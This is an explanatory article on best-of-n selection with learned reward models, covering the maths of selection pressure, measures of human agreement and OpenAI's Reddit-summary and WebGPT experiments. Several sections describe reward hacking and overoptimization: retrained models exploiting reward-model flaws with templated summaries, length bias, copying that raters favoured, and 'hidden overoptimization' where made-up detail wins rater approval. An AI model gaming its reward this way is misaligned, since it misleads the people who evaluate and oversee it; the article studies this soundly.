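# Best-of-n selection with learned reward models, and how long human raters go on agreeing with it

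## Reward models, best-of-n sampling and three measures of human agreement

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers train reward models for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as producing summaries, advice, stories or pictures. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n sampling, which some papers call reranking or rejection sampling. A language or image model produces n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score.

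A larger n gives the reward model more good answers to choose from, but also more chances to be wrong. The top-scoring answer out of four is usually decent, but the top-scoring answer out of several thousand may have some feature that the reward model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and the idea to earlier writers, including Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

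Several research teams have paid people, called raters, to judge or compare the selected answers, and recorded how the verdicts changed as n grew. The results are easy to misread, mostly because "human agreement" has at least three meanings in the literature.

### Training on comparisons

Training starts with pairs. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Raters often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in their survey of the field. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an unobserved value $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their values:

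$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score difference of 0 means that raters should be equally likely to prefer either answer. They should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and about 88% of the time when it is 2.

The network itself is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, trained theirs to minimize the logistic loss

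$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. This is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made. If the preferred answer is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is one point behind, the loss is 1.31, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 can't be interpreted without knowing where zero is, and Stiennon's team set zero at the average score of the human-written reference summaries. More importantly here, the loss rewards only predicting the rater's choice, whatever the reason for that choice. If raters lean towards longer answers out of habit, a reward model that gives points for length will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

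### Drawing n answers and keeping one

For a single prompt, the procedure is this:

1. Draw n answers independently from the base model, the language or image model that supplies the candidates.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-n sampling requires no retraining but takes n times the computation. With n = 1, it is the same as sampling from the base model. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order, such as doubling every score, leaves the choice unchanged.

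If all the answers the base model might give to a prompt are ranked by score on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary answer sits at 0.5 on average. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that the best of n sits, on average, at exactly n/(n+1) if no scores tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the selected answer's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, cannot exceed the same fraction against a fresh answer from the base model. This is because each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh answer beats the other n with probability at least 1/(n+1).

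By n = 16 the average winner is already at 0.94 on this scale. Any further gain from a larger n comes from choosing among answers in the top few percent, the score tail. The reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones hardly matters there, because the bad ones have already been eliminated.

### Selection pressure in nats

Researchers measure the strength of selection as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the base model's ordinary ones. Each answer the method returns has a ratio, its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the base model. The divergence is the average natural log of that ratio, expressed in nats. OpenAI noted in a 2022 post on the mathematics of the method that drawing until an answer falls into a chosen subset gives a divergence of minus the natural log of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top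 1% of answers therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive this, let $u$ be an answer's position on the scale from 0 to 1. All $n$ draws fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's position has density $n u^{n-1}$. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer at position $u$. Its average logarithm over the winner's position is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$.

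| n | Selection pressure (nats) | Highest possible win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 2,048 | 6.6 | 99.95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Pressure grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 4 answers to 64 adds only 2.5 nats for sixteen times the computation.

The formula is exact when the base model never repeats itself and no two answers tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as Beirami's team proved after several papers had used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The most selection can do is return the better answer every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At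 n = 64, the formula is therefore within 0.1 nats of the true value if no answer has more than about one chance in 80,000. A paragraph of freely sampled prose probably meets that condition, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to models with continuous outputs, such as image models.

KL divergence, measured in nats, is a poor basis for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, the other common way to use a reward model, which retrains the base model to produce high-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same effect, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this pattern with human raters, who found the two methods' outputs about equally good when their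 average reward model scores were equal, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model.

### One pool of answers for every n

To measure how quality changes with n, an evaluator can draw one pool of N answers per prompt, collect one verdict on each, and compute the expected verdict on the selected answer for every n up to N. This takes less work than repeatedly drawing 64 new answers and judging the winner, then doing the same for n = 16.

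Sort the pool by reward model score, with rank 1 the lowest. Now imagine choosing n of the N answers at random. The answer at rank $i$ wins only if it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Ratings of just four answers can show estimated quality rising and then falling as n grows. In an invented example, raters score four answers 4, 6, 9 and 5 out of ten, listed from the reward model's lowest-ranked to its highest-ranked. For n = 1 the weights are equal and the estimate is 6. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 6.5. For n = 3 the estimate is 6 again, and for n = 4 only the top-ranked answer counts, so the estimate is 5.

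According to *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025), this has become standard practice. But as n approaches N, the estimate rests on one or two answers per prompt, so it needs many prompts to be stable. Few teams could pay people to read 2,048 answers to every prompt, so at large n the method suits studies in which a second model does the judging. The verdicts must also be separate from the scores that picked the winner. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) show that reusing those scores can overstate how good the winner is, since a lucky score is part of the reason it won, and that one fresh score for the winner removes the bias.

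### Three things called human agreement

The win rate is the outcome that developers care about. It is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the selected answer to a fixed alternative, such as an ordinary answer from the base model or a human-written text. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) follow the common convention of counting a tie as half a win.

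The agreement rate between reward model and raters is a different quantity. It is the share of pairs on which the rater picks the answer that the reward model scores higher, and it always applies to a particular set of pairs. Sriraman and Block define their version, the rate of disagreement, on pairs of ordinary answers from the base model. These pairs are the easiest to collect, but they don't determine the outcome of best-of-n at large n.

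Another measure is the agreement rate among people, either between two raters or between a rater and a researcher. In the Reddit project, raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. On a set of summaries from one small model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Guessing would give 50%. These rates reflect how hard the task is and how well the raters understood it. They are also a baseline for the reward model, since one that matches a single rater 70% of the time is doing about as well as a second rater would.

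The win rate can rise while the reward model's agreement with raters falls. Suppose half of a base model's answers are on topic. Raters always prefer an on-topic answer to an off-topic one, and between two answers of the same kind they prefer the shorter. The reward model always scores on-topic answers higher than off-topic ones, but within each kind its scores are unrelated to length.

| n | Win rate against a base model answer | Agreement rate on pairs of selected answers |
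|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 72% | 56% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% |

At n = 4, at least one candidate is on topic 15 times out of 16, so raters are much happier with the selected answer. But two selected answers are now nearly always both on topic or both off topic, and the reward model does no better than chance on such pairs. The reward model itself has not changed. Selection has left few pairs with one on-topic and one off-topic answer, which are the pairs it ranks well.

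Something similar happened in the Reddit project, though with reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n. Raters clearly preferred the retrained models' summaries to those of the supervised models. Yet when both summaries in a pair came from the same model, agreement between raters and the largest reward model in this test fell from 69.7% for the supervised model to 62.3% for the retrained one. Agreement between raters also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, but that drop is less certain because the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points. The better summaries were probably harder to tell apart, both for raters and for the reward model.

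A high agreement rate on ordinary pairs is weak evidence about agreement at large n. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, cites several findings that a reward model's accuracy on pairs often correlates poorly with the quality of the language model trained on it, and attributes this to counting every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Sriraman and Block's theory gives the measure more support. If disagreement on ordinary pairs is low, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate. In the same theory, however, too large an n still favours answers that only the reward model rates highly.

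### Plateau and decline

In the invented example, the win rate levels off at 75%, so extra answers waste computation but don't lower the win rate. If the reward model instead scores longer answers higher within each kind, although raters prefer shorter ones, the win rate rises from 50% at n = 1 to 64% at n = 4, then falls to 56% at n = 16 and 52% at n = 64, as selection increasingly picks the longest on-topic answer available.

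Only the second case is overoptimization, the range of selection pressure in which the reward model's score still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term in this strict sense. A plateau needs no special explanation. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score suggests. A decline requires a worse kind of error. For instance, a reward model trained on moderately long answers may learn that length is good and keep adding points for it at any length. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong form of the law, in which measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Whether it occurs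 depends on the shape of the score distribution's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and still find that rare, very large errors can produce the strong form.

Early data will not settle whether the gain in human-rated quality will level off or turn down. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate this gain at a small selection pressure $d$ as $A\sqrt{d} + Bd$, where $A$ reflects how closely scores and human ratings move together and $B$ how the curve bends. They could predict the gain on new items from a few hundred rated ones, but they warn that a negative $B$ signals the start of saturation and does not forecast a downturn. They checked their predictions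 only up to 0.1 nats, which is less selection pressure than best-of-2 applies (0.19 nats).

Small samples also make it hard to tell a decline in win rate from a plateau. With 500 comparisons at each n, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3 points. An observed fall of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

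### When raters depart from the aim

So far the reward model has been judged against human raters, but raters' labels can also differ from what people actually intend. Gao and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from the one between the reward model and the labels, and leave it out of their experiments. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. OpenAI's post also notes that human preferences can fail to measure what matters, and sets the problem aside.

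The two failures look different in the data. When a reward model stops agreeing with its raters, the win rate eventually falls, and anyone who keeps asking raters will notice. But suppose researchers ask for accurate summaries, and raters in a hurry favour confident detail without checking it against the source. The reward model learns to score confident detail highly, so selection favours summaries with more of it, including some that is made up. The win rate rises while accuracy falls. This is an example of hidden overoptimization, in which raters' verdicts hold steady or improve while the quality that researchers asked them to judge gets worse.

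A win rate cannot reveal what raters miss, however many raters contribute. Someone better placed to judge, such as a researcher with more time or a specialist who checks the facts, has to examine the selected answers. Good agreement between raters and researchers on ordinary answers is reassuring evidence about the instructions, but much weaker evidence about what raters will miss at n = 1,000.

All this assumes that someone can state the aim of a task without relying on the raters' verdicts, and subjective tasks differ in how far that is possible. Stiennon and colleagues call summarization subjective because they think its quality is hard to quantify without human judgment. This is the sense of "subjective" that matters for best-of-n, where a person's verdict is the measurement if no answer key or program can settle which answer is better. Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a numerical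 "true reward" exists where comparisons are the only evidence, as in dialogue or creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that on open-ended requests, reward models' scores track human ratings significantly less well when the answers are of similar quality or when people disagree about them.

Yet a task can be subjective in this sense and still leave room for error. On the hardest pairs of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, but they agreed about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Some of the higher agreement may be politeness, but much of the disagreement was evidently about things one of them had overlooked. A summary can misreport its source, and a careful reader can point out the error to someone who missed it. With images, there may be no such error to point out. If raters are simply told to pick the image they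 like better, they can hardly get it wrong except by not looking, and hidden overoptimization loses most of its meaning.

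## Summaries of Reddit posts, judged at up to best-of-2048

In 2020, OpenAI researchers used reward models to choose from up to 2,048 summaries of the same Reddit post, then asked raters to judge the chosen summaries. They had also tried to learn from human judgments of summaries the year before. The reward model in that project learned its raters' preferences, but those preferences differed from what the researchers had meant to ask for.

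### Raters who favoured copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) worked with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI read a Reddit post or a news article with four summaries and picked the best one. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 such choices, then used reinforcement learning to retrain GPT-2 to produce high-scoring summaries. Raters were told to look for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, but nothing in their instructions discouraged copying.

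The retrained model was what the researchers call a "smart copier". It skipped greetings and preambles, but it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the Reddit posters' own on 96% of posts. Using the first three sentences of a post as the summary, which involves no learning, did just as well. Raters preferred those sentences to the poster's summary 97% of the time and to the retrained model's summary 55% of the time.

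Some of this preference was reasonable. Copied sentences are usually true, and when the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But accuracy is a weaker explanation for why copied sentences beat summaries by people summarizing their own posts. The researchers suspected that raters were taking a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much faster than judging whether it sums the post up. They didn't catch this in time because new judgments went into training as they arrived, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's choices by the time the quality checks flagged that person.

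Agreement rates also suggest that the raters shared a habit. Two of the researchers answered 100 questions that raters had also answered. Each question had four options, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time (±5 points), two raters 46% (±2), and a researcher and a rater only 38% (±5). (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and raters, apparently taken from the wrong row of its table.) Raters seem to have agreed with each other more than with the researchers, but the 8-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. If the raters did share a habit, averaging over more of them would not have removed it.

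This is at most a partial case of hidden overoptimization, since the copying model was more accurate than the alternatives. But it could not condense a post in new words, and the raters' verdicts did not reveal this. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it.

### Training the raters

For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues collected judgments in large batches so they could check each batch before training on it, and they worked much more closely with the raters. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post that accompanied the paper, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. Because the contractors' pay didn't depend on how many summaries they judged, they had one less reason to take shortcuts.

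New raters received paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare raters. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held video calls about disagreements and fired the weakest performers.

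The result was the 77% agreement between raters and researchers already mentioned, compared with 73% between two researchers. These figures come from choices between two summaries, so they are not directly comparable with the four-way choices of 2019. They can be compared on a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On that scale, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 17% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while agreement between two researchers hardly changed, from 48% to 46%. The task had probably not become much easier, so most of the improvement must have come from the raters.

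The raters' taste had changed too. In the new project, copied sentences did badly on Reddit posts, where they had won almost every time a year earlier. The team had filtered the posts this time, but a reversal this large is hard to explain by filtering. On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. This time the researchers checked 143 of the comparisons and agreed with the raters. In 20 of them, raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites write these highlights for people who have already read the headline. Some of the raters' preference for copied news sentences in 2019 may therefore have been justified too.

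The 77% still calls for some caution, because the team had trained and selected raters for agreement with the researchers and measured the rate on ordinary summaries from a single supervised model. On the comparisons behind the paper's main results, which included summaries by models retrained with reinforcement learning, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time (±3). That is a useful check on optimized text, but the paper gives no such rate for the winners of best-of-n at large n.

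### Four ways to pick a winner

The best-of-n experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3-style model that the team had trained to imitate the posters' own summaries. Each candidate summary was at most a few dozen words long. Raters compared only the winning candidate for each post with the poster's own summary, which made such a large n practical. At n = 2,048, testing on 500 posts takes about a million machine-scored summaries but only 500 human comparisons.

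Three of the four selectors were reward models. Two were the project's final models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the third was an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about 47,000 comparisons instead of 65,000. The fourth selector was ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. The reference here was the poster's own summary, so ROUGE used information that the reward models did not have.

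Stiennon and colleagues published the results as curves with a written description, but no table of values. Selection by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower win rate than selection by any of the reward models, and got worse much faster after its peak. Their wording suggests that the reward models' curves also peaked or flattened, but they do not give the n, or state that any of these curves had clearly turned down by 2,048. The unselected summaries probably started below a 43% win rate against the posters' summaries, since a supervised model ten times the size of the base model reached only 43%. OpenAI's public release of the project's data, *summarize-from-feedback*, contains evaluation comparisons as well as training ones, so it may be possible to recover the curves from it.

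ROUGE is the clear case of overoptimization here, although it is a formula rather than a learned model. On ordinary pairs from the base model it agreed with raters 57.7% of the time, barely more often than the rule "pick the longer summary" (54.4%). Selecting by ROUGE still helped at small n, because a measure weakly related to quality can weed out poor candidates even if it can't choose well among good ones. The reward models, which agreed with raters on 66% and 71% of the same pairs, kept helping up to larger n. With four selectors this is only a rough pattern, but it is the one Sriraman and Block's theory would predict.

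The final reward models also had the advantage of about 17,600 more training comparisons than the earlier version, according to the paper's list of data sources. In roughly six out of seven of these new comparisons, at least one summary came from a model or selection procedure that had been optimized for the earlier reward models' scores. Over 4,000 of them included a best-of-n winner, with n as high as 512. The final models were therefore trained on human judgments that exposed many of the earlier models' mistakes. Doubling the training data generally raised a reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 points, so this many ordinary comparisons would have added perhaps half a point. The new ones probably helped more at large n, because they covered the sort of summary that selection turns up. A developer who trains a reward model once, on ordinary answers, shouldn't expect it to hold up equally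 well at n = 2,048.

### When reinforcement learning pushed harder

The same paper also tests much stronger optimization pressure. The team used reinforcement learning to retrain the 1.3-billion-parameter base model against the earlier reward model several times, each time with a different penalty for moving away from the base model. A smaller penalty allows more aggressive optimization of the reward score. Raters then compared each version's summaries with the posters' own.

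Score differences translate into predicted win rates, so the researchers could plot predicted win rates alongside real ones. Under light optimization, raters liked the summaries better than before. Under heavier optimization, the real win rate fell further and further below the prediction, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences".

The most extreme version, which had moved 250 nats from the base model, summarized a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The paper's other examples follow much the same template whatever the post is about. Somebody "stubbornly" does something that is "negatively effecting" something else, often despite a "reasonable compromise offer", and many of the summaries end with "pls halp". The researchers note that these summaries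 still convey the rough gist of the post. But the raters could see that overoptimization had made the summaries bad, which took no expert knowledge.

The pleas for help probably come from the dataset, where roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Many of those posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The researchers tested whether their final reward models favored such questions on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. They added "What should I do?" to the poster's own summary and scored both versions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model gave the version with the irrelevant question a higher score about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about 26% of the time. The earlier reward model, also with 1.3 billion parameters, probably had the same weakness, which reinforcement learning then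 exploited.

### Whether best-of-2048 pressed hard enough

The two experiments almost certainly used the same reward model, since the earlier version in the best-of-n test has the same size and training data as the one in the reinforcement learning test. This raises the question of whether selecting from 2,048 summaries could have caused the same collapse.

Best-of-2048 would almost never return the "postponees" template, because the base model would almost never write it. The selection pressure at n = 2,048 is 6.6 nats, against 250 for the model that produced the template. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods in nats, but a simpler argument gives the same answer. Best-of-n can return a summary only if the base model has written it, and the chance that a particular summary appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. Best-of-2048 therefore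 can't make any summary more than 2,048 times as likely as it was under the base model. In the model at 250 nats, a typical summary is more than $10^{108}$ times as likely as it was under the base model.

It is harder to tell whether best-of-2048 reached the milder stage, where the win rate stops rising and begins to fall. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically got to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. If the same figure applied to best-of-n, best-of-2048 would be well short of the turning point, but best-of-n should reach that point with fewer nats than reinforcement learning.

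The reward model's score is a better measure, since summaries with equal average scores were about equally good. According to OpenAI, the best summaries from reinforcement learning had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of the posters' own summaries. If the base model's scores were distributed like the posters', the best of about 100 draws would reach that level on average. The base model's summaries were worse than the posters', so the actual number of draws needed must be larger. The estimate is also very rough because the percentile is taken across many different posts, while best-of-n chooses among summaries of one post. Still, 2,048 is about twenty times 100, so the experiment probably did reach the point where selecting with the earlier reward model could bring little further improvement. The researchers' remark that ROUGE peaked "sooner" is consistent with this.

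### Why agreement fell on the better summaries

The drop in agreement on the retrained model's summaries, mentioned earlier, may look like evidence of overoptimization, and we can test that reading with the paper's full agreement tables. Each column below covers pairs of summaries written by one model, and each figure is the share of pairs on which a rater made the same choice as the judge or rule on the left.

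| Agreement of a rater with | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| another rater | 68.6% (±1.7) | 70.8% (±2.6) | 60.4% (±5.9) |
| the 6.7B reward model | 70.8% (±1.8) | 69.7% (±1.1) | 62.3% (±2.1) |
| the 1.3B reward model | 65.8% (±2.0) | 67.5% (±1.1) | 57.4% (±2.0) |
| ROUGE | 57.7% (±1.3) | 56.9% (±0.6) | 49.9% (±2.1) |
| "pick the longer summary" | 54.4% (±1.3) | 56.9% (±0.6) | 55.8% (±2.2) |

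The larger reward model's drop is real, at more than three standard errors. But the lower agreement among raters limits how well any reward model could have done. Suppose that on every pair, each rater independently picks the better summary with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a reward model that is always right agrees with a rater with probability $p$. If $a$ is the agreement rate between two raters, the highest rate that the reward model can achieve is

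$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{a - \frac{1}{2}}{2}}$$

This gives limits of 82% for the supervised 6.7B model and 73% for the retrained one. Both limits are lower if some pairs are harder than others. The limit fell by about 9 points and the reward model's agreement by about 7. But the rate of 60.4% is so uncertain that one standard error either way moves the second limit to 65% or 79%. So the reward model may have got somewhat worse or somewhat better relative to what was possible.

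Reinforcement learning used the 6.7B reward model, so if training had mainly exploited that model's particular mistakes, its agreement with raters should have fallen the most. In the rest of the table, agreement also fell by 10 points for the 1.3B reward model and 7 points for ROUGE, neither of which was used in that training. Since these unrelated measures all got worse by similar amounts, the pairs most likely became harder to judge, which explains the results better than exploited mistakes in the reward model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two reward models learned from the same comparisons and presumably share some mistakes, and the preference for longer summaries hardly changed.

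A more basic reason to doubt that the drop was overoptimization is that the summaries had not got worse. Raters preferred the retrained 6.7B model's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, and the reward model still ranked pairs of them much better than chance.

### How much of the gain was length

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the retrained models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length. The researchers had expected this and used only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so that there would be enough summaries of similar length to compare.

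To separate length from quality, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the retrained 6.7B model's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

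Preferring longer summaries may be reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post within the 48-token limit. When raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, the retrained models beat the supervised ones on all four, with the biggest gain in coverage. A fall in accuracy alongside a rise in overall score would have suggested hidden overoptimization. Accuracy didn't fall, though raters still found some summaries inaccurate.

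The reward models, however, went further than the raters. The researchers asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, and then had other raters compare the versions. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, almost exactly as often as raters preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, raters preferred the improved version 76% of the time and the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. (The figures in the paper's main text differ slightly.)

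This bias would have been very hard to find in ordinary pairs of summaries. On summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, raters chose the longer one 54.4% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 54.3% of the time. On summaries from the retrained 6.7B model, raters chose the longer one 55.8% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 59.8% of the time. That gap is not much larger than the error in the figures, but the smaller reward model differed more from the raters, scoring the longer summary higher 62.0% of the time.

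Even a small bonus for length can decide the winner at large n, because the top few candidates out of 2,048 may otherwise differ very little. Stiennon and colleagues report length-controlled results for the retrained models but not for the best-of-n curves, so the share of the best-of-n gain that came from length is unknown.

### No repeat with raters since

These 2020 results came from models that are tiny by current standards. The summaries were a sentence or two long, and most of the posts came from a few forums. Larger reward models trained on more data would probably keep agreeing with raters at a larger n, but this experiment can't show how much larger.

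Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with paid raters at anything like n = 2,048. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit project with open models and reproduced its finding that results improve with model size, but they used reinforcement learning and measured win rates with GPT-3.5 as the judge. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) goes far beyond 2,048, with 60,000 candidate summaries for a Reddit post, but uses a reward model to judge them. Cost is the usual reason for replacing human raters. Gao and colleagues explain that detecting small differences in preference at many levels of optimization pressure would take too many human labels, so they use a large reward model instead.

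Choi and colleagues (October 2026) used real human ratings, including ratings of news summaries. They computed the effect of selection at values of n from 2 to 64 on texts that people had already rated, so no one rated newly generated text that selection had picked.

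## Answers with cited sources in WebGPT and GopherCite

A rater can check a summary against one short post, but an answer to "How does Google Fi work?" is harder to judge because it may contain errors that only an expert would notice. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind each built a system that searches the web and attaches quotations to its answers, so that raters could compare an answer with its sources instead of researching the question themselves. Both teams used best-of-n with up to 64 candidates and asked people to judge the winners. Although 64 is far fewer than 2,048, raters could go wrong in many more ways when judging these answers than when judging summaries.

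### WebGPT's raters and reward model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searches Bing, opens pages and quotes passages from them, then writes an answer of about a paragraph from the quotations. Almost all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 browsing sessions by human demonstrators, and used this imitation model as the base model for best-of-n.

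Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Each reward model took the question, the answer and the quoted passages as input, and a tie counted as a 50% chance of each answer winning.

The team took even more care over the raters than in the Reddit project. Most of the 56 contractors had a degree, and they were paid by the hour after a paid trial. A comparison took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, contractors rated how trustworthy each source was, marked every claim for how well the sources supported it, and only then chose the more useful answer. For most of the project, however, everything except the final choice was optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and the reward model learned only from that choice. Contractors agreed with the researchers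 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. Five contractors supplied about half of the data, so a habit shared by a few people could have had a large effect on the reward model.

The most important criterion for the final choice was whether an answer contained unsupported information. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues didn't require contractors to research the facts independently, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective.

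### Best-of-64 against three alternatives

With the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT model, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same base model 68% of the time. The version retrained with reinforcement learning beat the base model only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone. According to OpenAI, even best-of-4 helped significantly.

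In theory, best-of-64 could win up to 98.5% of comparisons, but raters disagreed too often for any method to come close. Under the simple model of rater error used for the Reddit summaries, 73% agreement between raters means each rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time. A win rate of 68% would then mean that best-of-64 returned the better answer about 77% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes all pairs are equally hard to judge.

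Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge with hindsight which visits were useful. The reward model also learned mainly from answers by imitation models and from best-of-n winners, so it had probably seen many of the mistakes that selection exploits. The final reward models in the Reddit project had the same advantage. Reinforcement learning produced the smaller gain even though it moved the model about 12 nats from the base model, compared with at most 3.2 nats for best-of-64.

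For its main evaluation, WebGPT used an efficient n for each model size: 4 for the model with 760 million parameters, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion. Because n increases with model size, comparing the three models can't isolate the effect of n. Raters preferred the largest model's selected answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them, so selection probably explains this result.

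The same model's answers beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test the team hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, and removed all citations from the model's answers. The team gave the contractors short new instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall, and to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious.

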